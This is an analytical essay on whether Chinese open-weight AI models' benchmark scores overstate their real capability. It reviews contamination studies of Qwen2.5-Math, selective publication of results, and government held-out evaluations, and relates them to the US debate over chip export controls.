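# Do Chinese Open-Weight Models' Benchmark Scores Overstate Their Real-World Capability?

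## What the accusation means and why it matters

AI developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare their models with rivals' models. Several Chinese companies now report scores close to those of the best American models. They also publish the weights (trained parameters) of many of their models, so anyone can download and run them. Most leading American models are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer's own product or programming interface. Critics say the Chinese scores overstate what the models can do in ordinary use. They use the informal word "benchmaxxing" for raising benchmark scores in ways that do not raise general ability as much.

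The dispute centres on four developers, whose models go out of date within months. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, followed its Kimi K2 series with Kimi K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro in October. It released the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). DeepSeek is phasing out V4 Pro, and announced in September that it would send all requests for that model to the smaller V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro is ready (DeepSeek, 2026). Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June, GLM-5.3 in August and GLM-5.4 on 23 November, though the weights of GLM-5.4 are still to come, according to Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026). Alibaba now offers only some of its new Qwen models with open weights. Its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, is closed, as Stan reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026), while Qwen3.8-Flash,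 a smaller model released in August, is downloadable, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026).

### Four claims under one word

"Benchmaxxing" runs together four different charges, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The bluntest form of the accusation is that nobody else can reproduce the developer's score. In principle, an outsider can test this by running the same model on the same tasks. A mismatch alone does not show dishonesty, because results also depend on the harness, meaning the software, prompts and limits within which a model runs. Outside results can also be higher than the developer's. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work at the command line, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives K3.1 Pro 65.7%. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis got 67%, as Franzen reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts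 with open weights leadership* (2026). To support the accusation, outside results would have to fall well below the developer's, in comparable harnesses, across several tests or releases.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers. It can happen by accident, since popular test questions circulate on the web and developers train on much of the web. Proving it directly would require finding the questions in the training data, which a model's published weights do not reveal, so researchers look for indirect signs. A contaminated model may complete a test question word for word from its opening, or score much worse on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Testers can guard against contamination by using a held-out benchmark, whose questions they keep from the public. This protection is imperfect for closed models, because testers have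 to send the questions through the developer's servers. Testers can run an open-weight model on their own machines, so the developer never receives the questions.

Training to the test is subtler because the developer trains on tasks that resemble the benchmark questions, not on the questions themselves. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) treats this as a less severe form of optimising for a benchmark than training on its contents. It also overlaps with good practice, since a developer who trains hard on realistic coding tasks will probably end up with a better coding model. The warning sign is a score that improves on the famous benchmark but not on other tests of the same skill.

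K3.1 Pro shows how hard it can be to tell targeted training from broad improvement. It is Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, which Moonshot AI says covered "hundreds of downstream domains". In Artificial Analysis's tests, K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from K3's 13%, but its score on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, rose only from 59% to 61%. Scores also rose from 58% to 73% on AutomationBench-AA, which covers business-software workflows, and from 58% to 95% on a cybersecurity test. The first two results alone look like targeted training, but a broad improvement at multi-step work would produce the same overall pattern, which is roughly how Franzen interprets it.

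In selective publication, a developer runs many tests and announces only the flattering results. Every published score is true, so the evidence has to come from the tests left out. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) reviewed the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with K3. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Vision tests and agentic tasks (jobs done in many steps with tools) made up 24 of the 35. The set included no tests of long documents, no safety-relevant tests in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and, in scaling01's judgement, no serious mathematics tests. On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

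An omission does not prove a motive, though, and Moonshot has published some poor results. Its October comparison includes a scientific-computing test on which K3.1 Pro trails OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 30 points.

### The comparative claim

The accusation usually includes the claim that Chinese developers do these things more than American ones, which can only be tested by comparing the two. If a Chinese model scores eight points lower on new questions than on the original benchmark, the drop is weak evidence for that claim unless American models have been tested on the same questions.

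Baack and colleagues provide a Western comparison group for selective publication. They catalogued the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models during 2025. Four of the developers were Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and seven were American or European. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. The share was 70.3% within the Western group and 64.7% within the Chinese group, so highlighting tests that nobody else reports was at least as common among the Western developers. Chinese and Western developers also both report results on their own tests. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks it had made, and Moonshot now quotes an internal "Kimi Code Bench".

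Western and Chinese developers favoured different tests. GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, ranked first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones. LiveCodeBench, a coding test, ranked first among Chinese developers and sixth among Western ones.

The catalogue is limited evidence here. Its 11 developers do not include Moonshot, and it covers only what companies chose to highlight, not what they ran and dropped. It also does not show whether anyone's training data contained the questions.

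### What memorised answers do to a score

Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions of a certain kind that it has never met. A benchmark has 100 such questions, and the model has memorised the answers to 25 of them. It gets those 25 right and solves 60% of the remaining 75, which is 45 more:

25 + 0.6 × 75 = 70

The score is 10 points too high. In general, a model with true success rate *p* that has memorised a share *m* of the answers scores *m* + *p*(1 − *m*), which overstates its true rate by *m*(1 − *p*). A stronger model therefore gains less from the same leak. At a true rate of 90%, the 25 memorised answers would add only 2.5 points.

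Memorised test answers can make an American model's lead over a Chinese one look smaller than it is, even when both models have memorised the same answers. Suppose that, without memorisation, the American model would get 80% of a 100-question test right and the Chinese model 60%. If both have memorised the same 25 answers, they score 85 and 70, so a 20-point lead looks like 15. If only the Chinese model has memorised them, the scores are 80 and 70, and the lead looks like 10.

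These calculations assume that the memorised questions are of average difficulty. Memorisation adds nothing to the score if the model would have solved all 25 anyway, and raises it to 85 if the model would have solved none of them.

### Capability at what?

Even a clean score measures performance on one kind of task. "Real-world capability" covers short coding jobs, agentic work that runs for hours, factual reliability (including whether a model admits that it does not know) and value for money. A model can be near the front on one of these and well back on another. The scores that Franzen collected for K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are a good illustration:

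| Test | Kind of task | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | Extended coding | 51.7 | 46.3 | Moonshot |
| AutomationBench-AA | Business-software workflows | 73 | 70 | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 52 | 61 | Artificial Analysis |
| CritPt | Physics problems | 25 | 32 | Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Scientific computing | 38.1 | 63.3 | Moonshot |

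Moonshot's rows combine scores from its own runs with scores published elsewhere, and the test conditions differed, so small differences between the scores mean little. The 25-point deficit in scientific computing is too large to dismiss for that reason.

The mix of tasks also changes the lag, which is how many months earlier the leading models reached a given model's current level. In the same week in July, scaling01 calculated that K3 lagged by about a month and a half on Artificial Analysis's index, where agentic and short coding tasks carry 58% of the weight, and by about five months on a broader index from Epoch AI.

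A model with a low price per token (a fragment of text the model processes) can still be expensive per job if it uses many tokens. K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the rates of Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis put the average cost of a task at $0.95 for K3, $1.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. K3 was therefore about a third of the price of Fable 5 but only a tenth cheaper than Sol, the other American model. A firm with routine work to automate may reasonably choose a cheaper model that is months behind, while a government worried about cyberattacks has more reason to care about the hardest tasks.

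### Why the size of the gap matters in Washington

Inflated Chinese scores would make the American lead look smaller than it is. If the leading models gain two points a month on some test, 10 spurious points would hide five months of lag. This matters because Washington discusses its China policy in terms of how many months Chinese models are behind.

The United States first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, on the reasoning that computing power limits what a developer can build. In the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch calls computing power the "single most important input to winning". Until the summer of 2026, the usual estimates put China six to twelve months behind the United States, and the US government's testing centre put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind.

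Then, on 16 July, Moonshot announced K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that America's "commanding lead" was gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" that a lag of six to eight months had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China. He was less certain when speaking to the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on". At that point Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the public evidence was mostly the company's own table and some quick outside rankings.

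People drew different conclusions from the small gap. In Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026), analysts took K3 as a sign of the limits of chip controls. The argument is that the controls were supposed to hold back Chinese AI, but a near-frontier Chinese model appeared anyway, so denying China chips does not deny it capability. That argument is stronger if China developed the capability itself. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said K3 disproved the idea that Chinese models are good only because of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, used the same release to argue against regulating American developers.

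Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wants tighter controls. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview with the council's president (Froman, 2026), he put China six to eight months behind and cited a joint American and British government assessment that K3 was closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. He also cited a White House statement that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from American labs. On his account, China keeps pace because chips and data get past the controls, and cutting off the remaining access would widen the American lead and give the United States time to write safety rules without fear of being overtaken.

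McGuire and the analysts who see the controls as failing disagree somewhat about the size of the gap, but much more about its cause. Their main disagreement is over how far behind China would be without American chips and model outputs, which no benchmark measures. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) similarly divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, and ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down.

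A large or growing gap supports a third argument, that the controls work. The best support for it so far dates from November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Z.ai had missed its November target for its next flagship, GLM-5.5. It also reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing power. The next day, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months.

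This is weak evidence for chip controls in particular. One source blamed the GLM-5.5 delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation. The new rule on overseas data centres had taken effect only on 19 November, so its effects could still only be forecast.

Benchmark inflation would weaken the argument that controls have failed, which depends on K3 being about as good as its scores. It would weaken McGuire's argument much less, because he already discounts Moonshot's claims in favour of a government test.

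## Evidence that models were trained on or for the tests

The most closely studied case of contamination involves Qwen2.5-Math, a family of small mathematics models that Alibaba released in 2024. It began with a puzzle about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training method, a model writes several answers to each question, a program checks them, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately broke the checking step.

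"Spurious Rewards: Rethinking Training Signals in RLVR" tested how different training rewards affected the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, rewarding only wrong answers added 24.1, and rewarding answers at random added 21.4. The wrong-answer and random rewards did little for Meta's Llama models or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2, and sometimes lowered their scores.

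Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model already had, either memorised answers or an underused skill. An early hint of memorisation came from comparing two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 questions. On the 2025 questions, which are newer than the models' training data, the weak and broken rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

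### Finishing questions the model had only half seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested directly whether models had memorized test questions. They cut off each question after 60% of its text, let the model continue, and counted how often it reproduced the missing text exactly and how often it answered correctly. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was given only the first 40% of a question, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It supplied the rest, about perfect powers and 2²⁴, and correctly answered 7, while Llama3.1-8B produced a different question.

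These are the shares of questions that each model completed exactly from the first 60%:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (competition) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two sets were released after the Qwen2.5 models. The two AIME sets are easy to compare because they come from the same competition a year apart, though each has only 30 questions. A model's ability to complete over half of MATH-500 word for word strongly suggests that the questions were in its training data.

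It is less clear whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B had also memorised the answers. Shown only 60% of each question's text, it answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly, while Llama3.1-8B answered 2.4%. But this version of Llama got only 1.6% right when it saw the whole question, which makes the comparison weaker evidence of memorisation.

A model could also restore a question from memory and then work out the answer rather than recall it. When shown 40% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored 39.2% of the questions exactly. It scored 72.2% on complete questions, so if it solved the restored ones at that rate, it would answer about 28% of all the questions correctly. It answered 41.2% correctly from the partial questions. Memorised solutions would explain the excess, but so would near-exact restorations or a tendency to remember the easier questions.

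### A benchmark nobody could have memorised

Wu and colleagues then built RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic problems that a program generates afresh. It starts from whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, and joins them at random in calculations of 1 to 20 steps. The answers often run to many decimal places, so a model would almost never earn an all-or-nothing reward. For an answer *a* to a problem whose true answer is *b*, the correct-reward condition therefore paid

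*r* = 1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*| / (|*b*| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 99.8 when the truth is 100 earns about 0.9.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable, and the small gains on 5-step problems faded on 10-step ones. Inverted rewards, which favour worse answers, quickly ruined performance. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct never passed its own untrained best-of-16 score, even with correct rewards, so some of Qwen's advantage in mathematics was real.

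Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked questions explain the strange gains on MATH-500, but their evidence doesn't quite establish this. The long arithmetic problems are new, but they are also less varied than those in MATH-500, so a habit that helps with MATH-500 may not help with a series of divisions.

Yan, Li and colleagues repeated the completion test on more models in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026). They found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba's next generation, but not in Llama3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B. They also traced recall in Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly to layers 18 to 20. Restoring those layers' original weights cut the retrained model's accuracy from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 questions that they classed as leaked, but made no difference on LiveMathBench.

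Their result depends partly on their definition of "leaked", which covers any question that the model got wrong before the spurious training and right afterwards. They also treat MinervaMath as contaminated, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4% of the benchmark's questions in Wu and colleagues' test. In a further experiment, they damped the neurons they had linked to recall whenever a detector flagged a question. Of 128 newly correct MATH-500 answers, 19 became wrong again. Most of the gain therefore survived, though damping may not block recall completely.

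### The case for hidden skill

Shao and colleagues instead explain the puzzle by Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code while working on a problem, although it cannot run the code. The model did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, and was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28% without. Training on broken rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Without any training, making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

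Random rewards might strengthen an existing habit because the training algorithm caps how far one update can raise a token's probability, in proportion to its current value. With a cap of 20%, a token at 50% can rise only to 60%. A token at 85% would reach the cap at 102%, which is impossible, so the cap never applies to it. Random increases and decreases would roughly cancel without the cap, but the cap tilts them towards whatever the model was already likely to write. Wu and colleagues accept this mechanism, but they think it favours remembered answers on MATH-500.

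In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that the tilt is too small to teach the model anything. They also found that random rewards improved a Llama model, which contamination of Qwen cannot explain. They argue that a strong model benefits because it writes fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

Prompt formatting accounts for much of the original gain. Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its official prompt, and training with random rewards raised its score from 49.4% to 70.8%. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model scores 50.6% with the official chat template and 72.2% with the question alone, so random rewards brought the model roughly to where it would have been without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that gains reported in this line of research should at least beat what better prompting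 achieves without training.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of OLMo-2, one of the models that had seemed immune, from late in its training. It scored 20.5% on newly generated word problems. They then trained it with random tokens in place of the questions, keeping the instruction to solve a maths problem and giving rewards at random. The best of 32 runs reached 68.5%, but no run got above 23% without the instruction. Because the test problems were new, the model could not have remembered them from a leak, so the training must have drawn out a skill.

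The best run overstates the typical gain, though. In another experiment from the same paper, a checkpoint that started at 13.5% reached 80% in its best run but gained only 4.5 points on average. Large gains from random rewards also appeared only after OLMo-2 had entered a training stage with more task-focused data. Such gains may therefore be a sign that a model was trained for a kind of task, whether or not the test questions leaked.

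*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls the cause of the random-reward gains an open question, because the studies used different prompts, algorithm settings and models. Even if the gains came mostly from formatting and hidden skill, the completion rates show that Qwen2.5 was very probably trained on MATH-500 questions.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when someone changes the numbers in a familiar question. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the original study, inferred that Alibaba had probably trained the model on near-copies of test questions with different numbers, though he thought this hard to confirm and still praised the models. Training on near-copies would fall between contamination and training to the test. But it does not easily explain exact completions, at least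 where the missing text contains the original numbers.

### What the Qwen team has said

Alibaba's Qwen team says it screened the training data for Qwen2.5-Math against benchmarks including MATH, the source of MATH-500. It counted a training sample as contaminated if the sample shared a run of 13 consecutive words or symbols with a test question and also overlapped with that question by more than 60%, measured by the longest sequence of words or symbols that appear in both in the same order.

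If that description is right, the questions got past a filter meant to stop them. Filters of this kind can miss reworded or translated questions. The questions could also have reached the general Qwen2.5 models, because Qwen (2024) reports training those models on the Qwen2.5-Math data, along with synthetic mathematics written by older Qwen models. None of the studies shows that anyone included test questions deliberately.

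The Qwen team does not appear to have replied publicly to Wu and colleagues. But two Alibaba researchers co-wrote a study with Yan and colleagues, who treat the contamination as established, and one co-wrote a paper with Chen and colleagues, who argue that contamination cannot be the whole explanation.

### From small models to the 2026 flagships

All of this evidence comes from small models and an old test. It does not show how much Kimi K3.1 Pro's or GLM-5.4's scores are inflated, and none of these studies ran the completion test on a model from Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Even for Qwen2.5, the 54.6% is the share of questions the model recalled, so it cannot be used as the share of memorised answers when calculating how inflated the score is.

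Wu and colleagues' tests of Qwen3 base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, give reason for caution about newer models. Given 60% of the text, the 4-billion-parameter model completed 21.8% of MATH-500 questions, the 8-billion one 32% and the 14-billion one 43.6%. Recall rose with size, and a flagship is many times larger, so it could remember more of whatever leaked.

The other reason is that assistant training hides signs of leaked text. The finished version of the 14-billion-parameter model completed only 7.4%, not far above Llama's 3.8%, even though its training presumably included the same leaked text as its base model's. A low completion rate in a finished model is therefore weak evidence that it saw no leaked text, and most closed developers give outsiders access only to finished models.

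### Buying practice for the test

Recent models learn much of their agentic skill in training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic checks, such as a codebase with a bug and a set of tests. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) says that a few leading American labs pay enormous sums for new environments, and that fast followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. He thinks Chinese labs can currently keep up on any test in Artificial Analysis's index that someone can turn into an environment or imitate with one.

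This would produce narrow gaps on established kinds of test and wider ones on newer work, such as accounting or law, where the data are more private. The American labs also train in such environments, and get them first, so the practice does not set Chinese developers apart. They may differ in having less money to spend on everything the popular tests leave out.

Lambert gives no prices or names of sellers in support. He calls it a "presumption" that the leading Chinese labs focus "slightly more" on benchmarks than American ones. Their incentive is to appear close behind the leaders. He also calls it naive to think that overfitting alone keeps them competitive, since he finds the models strong in use. His own example of a model whose excellent scores did not carry over into agentic work is Google's Gemini 3, an American model.

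Distillation could have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that distilled models may be more prone to benchmaxxing, because a student model can learn what a few benchmarks measure without gaining the teacher's wider knowledge. Scores for versions of Qwen2.5 distilled from DeepSeek's R1 fit this idea. The 7-billion-parameter version came close to R1 on MATH, scoring 92.8% against 97.3%, but fell much further behind on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, scoring 49.1% against 71.5%.

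Qwen2.5 models had probably seen MATH questions already, so some of the student's high score in that example may come from the leak. Epoch AI's own example is again American, namely OpenAI's "mini" models, which often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual recall. Distillation can only partly explain the capabilities of Chinese flagships. Both Epoch AI and Lambert stress that strong agentic models also need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own.

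### Are American models cleaner?

High scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified are suspect for both American and Chinese models. The benchmark tests whether models can fix real bugs in public software projects, and for a long time developers everywhere quoted their scores on it. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

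Fewer studies run the same contamination test on both Chinese and American models, and the two completion studies are the most useful of these. They provide evidence that Alibaba's models had memorised test questions, while two American models of similar size showed little or no sign of this under the same procedure. Wu and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Xu and colleagues that found signs that parts of popular benchmarks had entered the training data of language models, including early versions of Qwen.

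But Llama3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B are poor stand-ins for the American flagships that Chinese models are compared with today. Researchers could test them, and detect contamination in Qwen, because Meta, the Allen Institute and Alibaba all released base models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their flagships' base models private, so outside researchers can't run the most revealing form of the test on them.

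## Results on tests the developers could not see

A developer's score should be checked for accuracy before it is interpreted. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, has repeated some of the Chinese developers' tests on its own servers. CAISI (2026) reproduced DeepSeek's result for V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also reproduced Z.ai's results for that model on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026. On CAISI's own mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

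Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on models that eight developers released between 2023 and 2025, and compared its scores with the published ones. DeepSeek reported 71.5% for R1, and Epoch AI got 71.7%. Alibaba reported 71.1% for Qwen 3, and Epoch AI got 70.7%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the largest excess, with a published score 2.8 points above Epoch AI's. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so the comparison could easily miss an exaggeration of 3 or 4 points.

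Outsiders appear able to reproduce Chinese models' scores on short questions with definite answers, despite claims to the contrary. But reproducing a score doesn't show whether the questions leaked, because a model that has memorised the answers will score just as well for an outsider. Testing for leaks requires new questions.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April 2026. It committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them based on the results. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

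CAISI describes two of the nine benchmarks as held-out and uncontaminated. One is PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. It asks a model to rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language, and hidden tests check the result. The other is ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI used the "semi-private" version, which a few third parties may have seen.

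| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | public | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | public | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | public | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | public | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
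| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | public | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | public | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (coding) | held out | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | semi-private | 46% | no score | 63% | 79% |

V4 beat Opus 4.6 or came within a point of it on all five mathematics and science tests. It trailed by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. Critics of Chinese models' scores would expect this pattern.

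But V4 also trailed by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where CAISI estimated its score from a subset of the tasks. That test's hacking challenges are public, so secrecy can't explain the deficit. V4 may be weaker at cybersecurity and at work that takes many steps. DeepSeek's report covered none of the three tests on which V4 did worst. This might suggest selective publication, but DeepSeek had no access to one of the three, PortBench.

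GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored within three points of V4 on PortBench and within one point on SWE-bench Verified. Doing well on the familiar public tests and much worse on PortBench is therefore not unique to Chinese models.

### From scores to a lag in months

CAISI combines the results using item response theory, a method that examiners developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model succeeds at the task is

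*p* = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model's odds of success on a task, *p*/(1 − *p*), are then e raised to the power θᵢ − δⱼ, the model's capability minus the task's difficulty. When two models try the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their capability, because the task's difficulty cancels out. CAISI reports capability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.

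GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 means that its odds of succeeding on a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4's. On a task where V4 succeeds half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93%. On an easier task where V4 succeeds 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 99% of the time. The same difference in capability therefore produces a gap of 43 percentage points on the first task and 9 on the second.

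Some of the contrast in the table comes from easy tests, because mathematics tests on which every model scores above 90% leave little room for a gap. Comparing odds roughly corrects for this. GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 2.7 times V4's on GPQA Diamond, 4.4 times on ARC-AGI-2 and 4.5 times on PortBench. The gap is still larger on the less exposed tests, but the contrast is much smaller than 6 points against 33 or 34.

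CAISI estimates the lag in months by comparing the scores of the best Chinese models with the trend line for the best American ones. This estimate depends on how CAISI weights the tests. It gives its five domains equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract-reasoning test of the nine, so ARC-AGI-2 counts much more than any one of the three mathematics tests, where V4 did best.

### GLM-5.2, and a surprise about Opus

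CAISI's July report also put GLM-5.2 further behind than its developer's claim implied. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, which would put it at most about two months behind. CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, where it scored 41.7% against 60%. The July table leaves out ARC-AGI-2, so the six-month gap is not strictly comparable with the eight-month gap for V4.

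The same report shows an American model improving much more on a public test than on a private one. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test, and 60% on PortBench, which is private. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% and 60.7%. A Chinese model with those results would be accused of benchmaxxing. However, the standard error on PortBench is about four points, so Opus 4.8 could have made a modest real gain there.

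GLM-5.2's relative performance also depends on which American model it is compared with. It nearly matches Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified but is far behind it on PortBench. It trails Opus 4.8 on both benchmarks, and the odds differ by a factor of about 2.2 on each.

CAISI's other studies found their largest gaps in similar work. In September 2025, CAISI reported that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's V3.1. In December, it found that Kimi K2 Thinking did worse than GPT-5 and the older Opus 4 on agentic software and cybersecurity tasks, though it beat Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond. In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5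 for the best American models. Many of the tests in these studies were public. For the K3 comparison, the testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the American results are better than an ordinary customer could expect.

### Can CAISI be trusted on this?

CAISI has an interest in the outcome. It belongs to the Commerce Department, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When it published its first DeepSeek study, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench to check the results.

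There are still reasons to trust CAISI's numbers. It published findings favorable to DeepSeek, including that V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. UK AISI's figures are also close to CAISI's. It found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow cybersecurity tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks, a lag of four to seven months. Britain is not neutral between the United States and China, but its institute had less reason than CAISI to want a large gap.

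The harness, the program that runs a model as an agent, is a more serious worry. CAISI ran V4's agentic tests with a standard harness and a fixed budget of tokens. Using the same harness for every model makes the comparison even, but some models may need more help from it than others. Iozzo found in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus at finding bugs in harder software, and that a good harness closed most of the gap. Reproducing DeepSeek's GPQA score doesn't settle this, because answering a science question requires no harness. Some of V4's deficit on PortBench may be due to the harness, but nobody has measured how much.

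### The same comparison across 17 benchmarks

An analysis from May 2026 is much broader than CAISI's two held-out tests, comparing open-weight with closed models on eight private benchmarks and nine public ones, including FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-2 and GPQA Diamond. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and counts the months between the first closed model to pass a threshold and the first open-weight one. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, passed several thresholds that DeepSeek's R1 passed on 20 January 2025, so each counts as a lag of 4.3 months.

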